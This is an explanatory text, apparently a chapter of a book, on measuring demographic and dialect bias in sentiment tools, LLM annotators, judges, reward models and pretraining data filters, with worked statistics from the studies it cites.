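In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested how common such differences were. Their Equity Evaluation Corpus has 8,640 sentences built from eleven templates, seven of which contain an emotion word. Each sentence refers to a person either by a phrase such as "my son" or "my daughter", or by one of 40 first names, half of them common among African Americans and half among European Americans. Fifty teams in a competition ran their systems on the corpus without knowing its purpose. Their 219 submissions each predicted the intensity of one emotion, or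 overall sentiment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most submissions gave significantly different scores to the two sets of names:

| Predicted score | Submissions | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 46 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 46 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 45 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Overall sentiment | 36 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

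The results for gender were less uniform. For overall sentiment, 22 submissions gave higher scores to sentences about women and 9 to sentences about men.

The differences were consistent but small, averaging at most 0.03 for gender and about 0.01 for race, although one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. A gap of 0.01 would rarely turn a positive label into a negative one, but a researcher who compares average scores for two groups could mistake it for a real difference. The submissions also weren't independent, since many teams used the same word lists and pretrained models. Seshadri and colleagues later showed, with a newer classifier, that rewording the templates can change the result.

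A submission without a significant difference wasn't necessarily fair. On the four emotion tasks, these submissions' scores differed by about 0.04 on a typical gender pair, roughly twice as much as the others' scores, but the differences went in both directions. Most of these submissions also predicted the emotions in real tweets poorly, so their scores were noisy rather than unbiased.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad's baseline system was trained only on word counts from the competition's training tweets, yet it predicted more anger, fear and sadness for men than for women. Those tweets must therefore have contained the association. The system's racial differences had a spread below 0.002, compared with up to 0.15 for the competitors' sentiment systems. A system that only counts words can't learn anything about a name that is missing from its training data, so much of the racial bias may have come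 from the additional word lists and pretrained models that the teams used.

### Disability terms

Words for disabilities can change a score much more than first names do. In TextBlob, another free sentiment tool, "My neighbour is a tall person" scores 0.00, but the same sentence with "blind" instead of "tall" scores −0.50 (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023, *Automated Ableism*).

They put different terms into ten templates and compared the scores with those of control sentences that had no group term. These are the average changes:

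| Tool | Clinical terms ("depression", "hearing loss") | Everyday terms ("deaf", "blind") | Terms for non-disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Google Cloud | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 |

The choice of terms largely determines which tool looks biased. An audit with only clinical terms would have found no problem with TextBlob, and one with only everyday terms would have missed most of the problem with VADER. VADER probably scores the words "depression" and "loss" themselves as negative.

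Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools are biased against disabled people, but the evidence from template sentences is weak for Google's tool. Everyday disability terms lowered its scores no more than terms for non-disabled people did, and common adjectives such as "new" and "big" lowered them by 0.05. The evidence from sentences adapted from Reddit and Twitter is somewhat stronger. There, the mean was −0.09 for clinical terms and −0.01 for terms for non-disabled people. Google may have changed its model since 2023.

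Whether a lower score is an error depends on what the label is meant to measure. "My friend has depression" describes something sad, so a human rater might reasonably call it negative. But if sentiment means the writer's attitude towards the friend, the sentence is neutral, so a negative label is wrong.

### African American English

VADER's negation rule can also give the wrong sign to double negatives in AAE. The code reverses the valence for each negative, so "It ain't never good" scores +0.26, while "It isn't ever good" scores −0.34. Replacing "good" with "bad" produces the opposite error. These errors could cancel out in an average, so a builder might see no score gap between dialects even though many individual labels are wrong. VADER also has special values for only seven idioms, including "the bomb" and "bad ass", so other negative words that speakers use as praise keep their negative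 valence.

Andrade, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested VADER, TextBlob and a trained model called Flair on tweets, YouTube film reviews and interviews. They counted how many expressions from a dictionary of African American English each text contained, and adjusted for swearing and grammar. VADER gave higher negative scores to tweets and film reviews that contained more of these expressions. Flair showed a similar pattern only in the interviews, and TextBlob showed it in none of the three.

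However, the count is a poor measure of dialect. White interviewees from Ohio used about 0.97 of these expressions per sentence, and African American interviewees about 0.96, so many of the dictionary's entries must also be common in other varieties of English. The study also paired sentences that had similar meanings but very different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more of the expressions in 187 pairs and fewer in 30. But these figures combine the three sentiment tools with three toxicity classifiers, and the study used a loose threshold for similar meaning. The double-negative example is clearer evidence of a problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

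### Regard

Even a perfect sentiment tool might not show how a text presents a group. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) found that two popular tools rated a sentence about someone who had worked as a pimp for 15 years as neutral, although most people look down on that occupation. They proposed instead measuring "regard", or how favourably a text makes readers see the group it mentions. For example, a sentence about a kind man who died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard.

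People labeled sentences from two language models for both sentiment and regard, with "XYZ" replacing the group's name so that it couldn't influence the labels. VADER's scores correlated with the human sentiment labels at 0.74 and with the regard labels at 0.61. The correlation with regard was lower for sentences about occupations (0.54) than for more general descriptions of a person (0.69), which tend to contain more emotional adjectives.

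Sheng and colleagues then trained a regard classifier on 212 of the sentences. It was right about 79% of the time on a test set of only 30, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 62% to 90%. On text from GPT-2, its negative scores differed more between groups than VADER's did, and Sheng and colleagues concluded that sentiment may understate a model's bias. That is plausible, but some of the extra difference could come from the classifier. A user can reduce this risk by replacing the group's name with "XYZ" before scoring, as the researchers did for their annotators.

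Fleisig and colleagues object that the classifiers used to label machine-written text were generally trained on human writing. Sheng and colleagues' regard classifier is an exception, as it was trained on the output of language models. But that output came from early models completing short templates about gender, race and sexual orientation, so the classifier's accuracy on a modern model's long answer about religion is uncertain. Researchers still use it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of bias in language models, subtracts the classifier's negative-regard score for a Wikipedia reference text from its score for a model's text.

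In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe regard as more stable than the other scores because its averages on StereoSet were all between about 0.41 and 0.43. Similar averages aren't evidence of accuracy, since a classifier that gave every text 0.42 would be even more stable. The averages also cover broad categories such as religion, so a low score for one religion and a high score for another could cancel out. On WinoBias, the regard and sentiment gaps were both almost zero, which gives no reason to prefer regard.

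The same survey reports regard gaps on GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages for testing how systems interpret pronouns, and on BOLD, where texts about Muslims scored lower than texts about Christians. It says the BOLD gap may come from bias in the scorer, citing the dataset's "controlled structure". But BOLD's sentence openings come from different Wikipedia articles, so their content differs too. These gaps show that regard scores aren't always stable across groups, but they don't show whether the classifier is biased.

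### Subtracting the tool's own gap

Bias in a sentiment tool is especially misleading when researchers use the tool to judge a language model. Suppose a chatbot writes short texts about blind people and sighted people. The tool gives the texts about blind people an average score of 0.05 and those about sighted people 0.30, so the chatbot appears to write less favourably about blind people. The researchers then use the tool to score neutral sentences that differ only in the words "blind" and "sighted".

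| Texts | Blind | Sighted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's texts | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| Neutral sentences | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Gap after subtraction | | | −0.05 |

Most of the apparent bias came from the tool. The remaining −0.05 is less certain than either original gap because subtracting one gap from the other combines their errors. If each gap has a standard error of 0.03 and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.042 and a 95% interval from about −0.13 to +0.03, so the chatbot may not be biased at all.

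This correction works only if the group word changes the score by the same amount in the chatbot's texts as in the neutral sentences. With VADER it often doesn't, because the final formula compresses large values. Suppose a chatbot writes equally warm texts about students from poor and rural families, and the valences in each text add up to 8 before "poor" is included. The texts score 0.84 with "poor" and 0.90 with "rural", a gap of −0.06. Subtracting the neutral-sentence gap of −0.46 gives +0.40, so the chatbot appears to favour poor students strongly. Researchers could use a better baseline, with sentences about as positive as the chatbot's texts, or compare the sums before the final formula is applied.

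Trained models can have the same problem. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test, gender words changed the predicted sentiment slightly more in sentences without emotion words than in the full corpus. The baseline also has to match the chatbot's wording, because a correction based on "blind" may be wrong for texts that say "visual impairment" or repeat the group word several times.

Testing a tool on neutral sentences won't catch every error either. If the tool misses subtle insults against one group, its scores for neutral sentences may be fair while its scores for hostile texts about that group are too high. Detecting this error requires human labels for some of the chatbot's own texts.

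## Language models as annotators and judges

A toxicity classifier or sentiment tool measures whatever its training labels or word list defined. A general-purpose language model can apply any definition a builder puts in the prompt, so the same model can label toxicity in one project and politeness in the next. But its training still affects the labels, and a better definition doesn't always remove a difference between groups.

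### Annotators, judges and reward models

A language model prompted to annotate text receives the text and a labelling guide, such as a definition of hate speech with a list of permitted answers. The guide can introduce bias, for example if the definition leaves out a group. Bias can also come from what the model infers about the author. If a first name or a feature of dialect suggests an ethnicity, the model may rely on a stereotype where the text gives no evidence.

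A pairwise judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one. Developers use judges to compare models and to produce training data. A judge may favour the language or dialect it handles best, regardless of the answers' content. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so researchers usually run each comparison in both orders.

A reward model gives each answer a numerical score. Its developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone, often a crowdworker, has marked the better one. In the usual formulation, the scores predict that choice:

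P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. If annotators marked down answers in AAE, the reward model learns to do the same. If the training pairs contain hardly any AAE, training does little to constrain its scores for AAE. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so training doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable. This is a problem for anyone who uses the raw scores as labels.

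### Names and dialect in 19 models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Petter Törnberg analysed more than four million model judgements. He put 200 first names into 211 short self-introductions and asked 19 models 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or hireable. He then compared the answers for minority names with those for white names in the same text.

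The gaps were mostly small. They were statistically significant in 116 of 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group, after correction for multiple tests. Eighteen models called people with Black names aggressive more often, but by an average of only 1.2 percentage points. The largest average gaps were 7.6 points in favour of Arab names for hireability and 6.0 points against Black names for self-discipline.

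Agreement among the 18 models is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, because the models all received the same texts and names and probably learned from much of the same web text. Some of the gap could also be due to age rather than ethnicity, because several of the Black women's names, such as Bessie, Hattie and Mable, suggest an older generation than Madison or Emily.

The introductions also contained almost nothing relevant to the questions. One reads: "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models had to answer yes if a statement was more likely than not to be true, so they had to guess. The gaps may be smaller in texts that contain real evidence about the person.

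*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) compared the labels models gave to identical texts containing either the name of a person they already had information about or one of four control names, including one that differed from the real name by a single edit. Models sometimes used that information to assign labels the text didn't support. Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the real person, so checking the facts wouldn't have exposed the problem. An option such as "the text doesn't say" would at least remove the need to guess.

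Törnberg's second experiment used 15 introductions and 20 confrontational or frustrated messages, each in AAE and in standard American English. The gaps were much larger:

| Question | AAE minus standard, percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 |
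| Angry | +15.3 | 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 |

The gap in professional tone is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Many employers consider standard grammar part of a professional tone, so human raters might give similar answers, and whether those answers are wrong depends on how professional tone is defined. The gaps in anger and toxicity are clearer evidence of bias, because both versions express the same message. These gaps may still overstate the effect in ordinary writing, since Törnberg created the AAE versions by applying a list of nine features wherever the grammar allowed.

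The two experiments gave opposite results for hiring. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average, but rated AAE writers as much less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers trained their models against discrimination by name, which is easy to audit, and overcorrected. An audit that used only names would have missed the larger bias.

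### Comparing texts side by side

How a builder groups texts in a prompt can also affect the gap. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 AAE tweets that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the AAE versions worse even when they saw each tweet separately, and the gap grew when both versions appeared in the same prompt. One of the models was a version of Llama, and other versions of Llama didn't consistently show this increase.

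Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in widened the gap further. But in a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, information about dialect made human annotators less likely to call AAE tweets offensive. A note about dialect in a labelling guide may therefore reduce bias in human annotators' labels but increase it in a model's.

Given these results, some of the large gaps in Törnberg's dialect experiment may come from the contrast within a batch, since the texts were sent in batches of ten that mixed AAE and standard English. Builders who combine texts in one prompt to save money create the same conditions.

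### Hate against women in models from 2026

High overall accuracy can hide a large error for one group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models that suit large-scale labelling, among them DeepSeek Flash and Hy4 Preview, in September 2026. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck and filled each one with seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. For each group g, they calculated the excess error:

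Δ = average over templates of (error for g − average error for the other six groups)

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) above 0.95 on HateCheck. Yet Hy4 missed roughly one in ten hateful sentences about women, such as "Women are just so sickening," but fewer than one in fifty of the same sentences about other groups, an excess of 8.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's excess for women was 4.4 points.

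Some of the errors are more debatable. "I really can't stand women like you" could be a remark about one person, and Hy4's explanations often described it that way. But Hy4 classified the same wording as hate when the sentence was about another group. In 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song analysed for Hy4, its explanation denied the attack on women or treated it as personal, while its explanation for at least one other group mentioned protected status.

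Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. It doesn't mention immigrants, and one model began to miss more hate against them.

When the wording was the same, the models' errors on harmless sentences hardly depended on which group they mentioned. The raw results differed more between groups because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some of them. A developer who relied on the raw results would have blamed the models for a difference in the test set.

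### Stated identities and null results

Some tests find no disparity by race or gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated a patient's pain and decided whether to recommend strong opioids. Changing the patient's stated race and sex, or only the name, made no statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The researchers used only six clinical cases, so the result may not hold for others.

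*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports a similar result for judges given labels describing an answer's author. Labels for gender and ethnicity had no systematic effect, but labels for education had a large one. In the most extreme case, the "educated" label shifted one model's verdicts by 74%. If two ethnic groups differ in education, such a judge could disadvantage one of them even if ethnicity labels don't affect its verdicts.

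The judges' explanations were a poor guide to these effects. Some judges mentioned ethnicity although it didn't systematically change their verdicts, and most rarely mentioned cues that did. Explanations like Hy4's can suggest what to test next, but only comparing the labels shows whether a cue matters.

### Judges and the language of an answer

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo et al., January 2026) tested whether judges prefer answers in English. It used 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professional translators had translated into 14 other languages. Each judge was prompted to ignore the language and choose between the correct answer and a wrong one. In the mixed-language test, one answer was in English and the other was in a second language.

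The English preference is a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second would have a preference of 0.20. If the correct answer is in English half the time, this judge chooses English 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, or 60% overall.

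Most of the judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, still almost always preferred English answers, while M-Prometheus, a model trained for multilingual judging, almost always preferred answers in the language of the question. Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, but in only one answer order, so the order may have affected its result.

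They then tested whether the preference for English is really a preference for text with low perplexity. For several open models, they fitted two regressions. One predicted the judge's preference from the difference in log-perplexity between the answers, and the other also included the language:

preference = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in log-perplexity) + γ(language)

The γ terms would be zero if perplexity fully explained the judges' preferences. Judges tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding language as a predictor helped most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

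Perplexity therefore seems to explain only part of the bias, although the test probably overestimates the rest. The perplexity measurements were noisy, which makes perplexity look less important and language more important. The regression also assumes a straight-line relationship, and the γ terms would absorb any departure from it. For Yoruba, a simpler explanation is that some judges may not have understood the text well enough to recognise a correct answer, since they were close to guessing when they compared two Yoruba answers.

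### Reward models and African American English

The evidence on reward models depends heavily on how researchers produce the AAE text. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) mainly used 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer. The researchers converted the prompts and answers to AAE with rules for grammar and spelling, then tested 17 reward models. All 17 picked the better answer less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. For a prompt asking for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher in standard English but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher in AAE.

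All 17 models also scored the AAE version of an answer lower than the standard version, with Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. Even when the prompt was in AAE, they scored standard English answers higher. Training a chatbot with these scores will push it away from AAE. Whether that is a fault depends partly on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found an AAE chatbot less desirable than a standard English one.

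On 2,365 human-written pairs, six models significantly preferred standard English, nine preferred AAE and two showed no significant difference. These results may differ from the benchmark results because the texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models don't normally score. Translation may also explain the difference. The AAE version was the translation in the benchmark but the original in most of the human-written pairs. If reward models penalise awkward translations, this would lower the scores of AAE in the benchmark and of standard English in most of the human-written pairs. To separate the effect of dialect from that of translation, AAE speakers would have to write both versions of each prompt and answer.

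Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in standard English and African American English (AAE). Eight scored the two dialects significantly differently, but the effects were small (d of at most 0.25). On average, the models favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and AAE for logic and planning.

This result is consistent with Mire and colleagues' finding, because Elle changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. When a reward model compares two answers to one question, an equal shift in both scores cancels out. The shift would matter if a builder kept only answers that scored above a fixed threshold, since the same answer might pass when the question is in one dialect and fail when it is in the other.

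Elle's study also casts doubt on familiarity as a full explanation. All nine language models in a related test had higher perplexity on the AAE problems than on standard English ones, typically about 1.75 times as high. If reward followed familiarity, the reward models should have favoured standard English on every task, but they did not.

### Agreement with annotators is a different question

Several studies measure which annotators' judgements a model reproduces, rather than how it treats texts by or about different groups. A model can agree equally with two groups of annotators and still treat the two groups' texts differently. Suppose Black and white annotators label the same 1,000 posts, 100 of them in African American English (AAE), and all agree that every post is harmless. A model wrongly flags 20 of the AAE posts and 45 of the other 900. It agrees with both groups of annotators on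 93.5% of the posts, but its false-positive rate is 20% for AAE posts and 5% for the rest.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the two groups of annotators disagree about some borderline posts, which are equally common in both dialects, and the model always gives these posts the same label as the white annotators. It treats the dialects alike but reproduces one group's view of what counts as toxic.

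The evidence that language models agree more with some demographic groups than with others is weak. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown and colleagues (2025) compared three models with human annotators on four tasks, using three prompts for each. Which groups the models agreed with more depended on the dataset, although the researchers had expected them to agree more with majority groups. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators about toxicity in one set of social media posts. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with a group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted the models' agreement much better than demographics did.

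Alipour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion across five datasets, except that the models' labels correlated less with Black annotators' labels than with white annotators' labels in every dataset. The odds of exact agreement were about 7% lower for Black annotators. Adjusting for text difficulty and the study's other non-demographic factors increased the difference to about 11%, so these factors don't explain it.

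Their finding that demographics explained little of the variation is compatible with a gap of several percentage points between groups. If a model agrees with 62% of one group's labels and 57% of another's, and the groups are the same size, group membership explains only about 0.3% of the variation in individual agreements.

Reward models may differ more. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that they reflect the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and that describing a group in the prompt wasn't enough to correct this. Asking an annotator model to play a member of the group doesn't reliably help either. Across 36 combinations of annotator attribute and target group, Giorgi and colleagues found significant bias in both people and the model imitating them, but the two biases were almost uncorrelated in strength and direction (r = −0.1).

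### Tests before using a model's labels

The test texts should come from the pipeline, and the model should receive them as it will in production, with the same prompt and batch size. A test for bias by mentioned group should swap the group's name in both harmless and harmful texts, because a model like Hy4 can score harmless texts without bias and still miss attacks. A test for an effect of the author's inferred identity should use several names per group, matched for age and social class.

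Törnberg's results for hiring show that testing with names can't replace testing with dialect pairs. If the pipeline uses batches, the test should cover the pairs both separately and in mixed batches. A pairwise judge should also be tested on each pair in both orders, and a reward model needs separate tests for the dialect of the prompt and that of the answer.

It helps to repeat these tests with several versions of the labelling guide, including one without the definition and one that names every relevant group. A gap that appears in only one version may be due to that version's wording. If the gap persists across versions, rewriting the guide is unlikely to fix it.

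Repeated runs reduce random variation in the model's answers, but they can't make up for a small set of texts. With n pairs and k runs of each, the standard error of the average gap is:

standard error = √((σₚ² + σᵣ²/k) / n)

Here σₚ is how much the true gap varies between pairs, and σᵣ is how much a single pair's measured gap varies between runs. Suppose both are 0.2. With 50 pairs, the standard error is 0.040 after one run and 0.031 after five, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.028. One run on 100 pairs also gives 0.028. Törnberg's dialect experiment produced 144,402 answers from only 35 pairs of texts, so its results are much less certain for other texts than you would expect from the number of answers.

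Providers can update a commercial model without changing its name, so builders should keep the test texts and run them again before each large labelling job.

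## How a score cut-off changes who remains in a filtered corpus

A small difference between two groups' scores can produce a large difference in how much of each group's text passes a filter. The gap in pass rates depends on where the developers set the cut-off and how many filters they use.

### The arithmetic of one cut-off

Suppose a filter removes every text that scores above a cut-off. Scores for texts by groups A and B are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, but B's mean is 0.3 standard deviations higher. Before filtering, 5% of the texts are by B. The cut-offs below are in standard deviations from A's mean.

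| Cut-off | A's texts removed | B's texts removed | Ratio | B's share of the remaining texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 1.5 | 4.5% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 61.8% | 1.2 | 3.9% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 90.3% | 1.1 | 3.1% |
| −2 | 97.7% | 98.9% | 1.0 | 2.4% |

Raising the cut-off from 1 to 2 raises the ratio of the removal rates from 1.5 to 2.0, because a shift in the mean matters most in the thin tail of the curve. But the corpus changes less, because a cut-off of 2 removes few texts from either group. With a cut-off of −2, the two removal rates are almost equal, but B's share of the corpus falls by half. An audit that reports only the ratio would therefore rank the filters' effects on the corpus in the wrong order.

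Some real pipelines are close to the bottom row. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives the example of DCLM-Baseline, a training corpus that keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table is only a rough guide, because real scores rarely follow a normal curve.

### Several filters in a row

Most pipelines use more than one filter. If the filters work independently, each one multiplies the odds that a remaining text is from B:

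odds after = odds before × (k_B / k_A)

Suppose 95% of a corpus's texts come from group A and 5% from group B, and the corpus passes through three filters in turn. Each filter keeps 80% of the A texts that reach it and 60% of the B texts. Together they keep 51.2% of A's texts and 21.6% of B's, so B's share of the corpus falls from 5% to about 2.2%.

But the filters may overlap. If all three would remove the same texts, the second and third change nothing, and B's share falls only to 3.8%. Testing each filter separately on the original text can't distinguish these cases. A builder needs to measure each filter on the text that the previous ones left, then compare the final corpus with the original.

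### The C4 blocklist

The best-known example of a filter that removed far more of one group's text used a list of words rather than a score. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus of 365 million web documents from 2019 used to train the language model T5. C4's makers deleted every document that contained any word on a blocklist that originally kept offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

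Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, and used a dialect model trained on tweets to assign each document to a variety of English. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

These are flag rates, not false-positive rates, because nobody labelled the removed documents in each dialect. Part of the difference could come from pages the list was meant to catch. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of these, most were offensive or sexual, but 22% of the documents with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither.

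The rule also removes long documents more often, since a single listed word is enough to exclude a page. If one word in 5,000 is on the list and the words occur independently, a 500-word page has about a 10% chance of removal and a 5,000-word page has a 63% chance. Counting listed words per thousand would avoid this.

### Filters for quality and language

Many later filters score a page by its similarity to text that the developers consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier, ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers, and compared the average scores of 968 schools.

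Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas had higher scores, as did larger schools. The individual effects were modest. Doubling the median home value in a school's area was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and schools in fully urban counties scored about seven points above those in fully rural ones. Together, the school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation in scores.

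Topic mattered much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. The comparison between schools doesn't adjust for topic, so part of the gap between areas may come from what students write about rather than how they write.

The scores also matched other measures of quality poorly. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had similar scores. For essays from English proficiency exams, the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiner's grade did, and essays about advertising scored highest. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction. The classifier measures similarity to its reference texts, so a developer who chooses those texts also decides which topics and genres remain in the corpus.

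These average scores don't show how many articles a real pipeline would have removed. GPT-3's developers sampled pages according to their scores instead of using a fixed cut-off, which gives low-scoring pages some chance of being kept.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, measured removal rates for a much wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, and used this page to identify the site's topic, its location and, for individuals, the owner's occupation. They then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. One set of filters came from DeepMind's Gopher model, which has rules about length, repetition, symbols and common words. These are the lowest and highest removal rates under the Gopher rules:

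| Characteristic | Lowest removal rate | Highest removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Occupation | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

The range is much wider for topics and occupations than for regions. Lucy and colleagues read pages from the topics that filters removed most often and found many product lists whose original pages had probably relied on pictures. Removing these pages may be sensible, but it also removes text from people who mainly publish images.

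Filters that identify English can disadvantage writers outside English-speaking countries. The software treats each page as having only one language, so an English page with some Hindi on it receives a lower English score. Cut-offs also vary widely between pipelines. C4 required a probability of at least 0.99 from one language detector, while other corpora required only 0.5 from a different detector. The study began with pages that had already passed a cut-off of 0.5, so it may underestimate how many English pages these filters remove.

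### Twelve corpora and sixteen filters

The broadest study of dialect and filtering is by Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*. They searched 12 training corpora for AAE with the same dialect model that Dodge and colleagues had used. They found very little in any of them:

| Corpus | Share of documents identified as AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
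| C4 | 0.07% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering, contains more AAE than FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. This suggests that heavier filtering leaves less AAE, but the corpora also differ in their sources. The two versions of C4 are a better comparison because they differ only in the blocklist. The blocklist removes 37% of AAE documents, reducing their number from 447,032 to 280,604, but about 8% of all documents. Some of the other figures are less reliable. For example, the published counts for RedPajama-v2 imply a share of 0.39%, about twice the published percentage.

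Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. They selected equal numbers of documents in African American English (AAE) and white-aligned English, each with a probability of at least 0.8 of being in that variety. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE documents worse average scores than the white-aligned English documents.

- The language filter, which estimates whether a text is in English, scored AAE lower.
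- The toxicity classifier also gave AAE worse scores.
- The other 14 consisted of seven classifiers that measure similarity to reference texts, one perplexity filter and six filters based on language models' ratings. Eleven of them scored AAE lower. Two of the three exceptions were similarity classifiers that use Wikipedia as their example of good text.

The count of 13 shows the direction of the differences but not their size. With roughly 235,000 documents, a gap of about 0.01 standard deviations is statistically significant. At a cut-off that removes half the corpus, such a gap would change the removal rate by less than half a percentage point. Deas and colleagues compared average scores without applying any cut-off, so their results can't show how much AAE each filter would remove.

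The AAE documents were also about 35% shorter on average than the other set, and probably differed in topic. In Gururangan and colleagues' study, doubling an article's length raised its quality score by about nine points, so length could explain some of the gap in similar filters. The result for the perplexity filter is more plausible because it agrees with the earlier evidence from parallel texts.

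Eleven of the 16 filters gave better scores to transcripts of spoken AAE than to AAE tweets or hip-hop lyrics, and 12 gave better scores to the tweets than to the lyrics. But conversation transcripts are rare on the web. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

### Was the text in African American English?

A more serious problem is that many of the documents may not have been in AAE. Deas and colleagues asked three AAE speakers with linguistics backgrounds to check 1,054 texts from C4 that the dialect model had identified as AAE. The table shows how often the annotators found any recognisable feature of the dialect.

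| Probability from the dialect model | Documents in C4 | Texts with AAE features, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

The annotators agreed with the model less often as its confidence rose. Many of the texts they rejected were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which resemble the vocabulary of the tweets used to train the model. On web pages, the 0.8 probability threshold that researchers often use to be safe produces a worse sample than a lower threshold.

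Weighted by the number of documents, only about 30% of the C4 texts above 0.8 had AAE features. The proportion may differ in RedPajama-v2, the corpus used for the filter test, but a similar error there could explain the whole gap between dialects. Suppose 30% of the "AAE" documents are really in AAE and a filter scores them like any other text. The other 70% are keyword lists, which the filter scores 0.5 standard deviations lower. The average gap is then 0.35 standard deviations, although the filter has no bias against AAE.

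The same error affects the C4 figures. Some of the 42% of AAE documents that the blocklist removed may have been lyrics or keyword lists. At least 12% of the AAE documents that remained in C4 shared a sequence of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Among the remaining texts that did have AAE features, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

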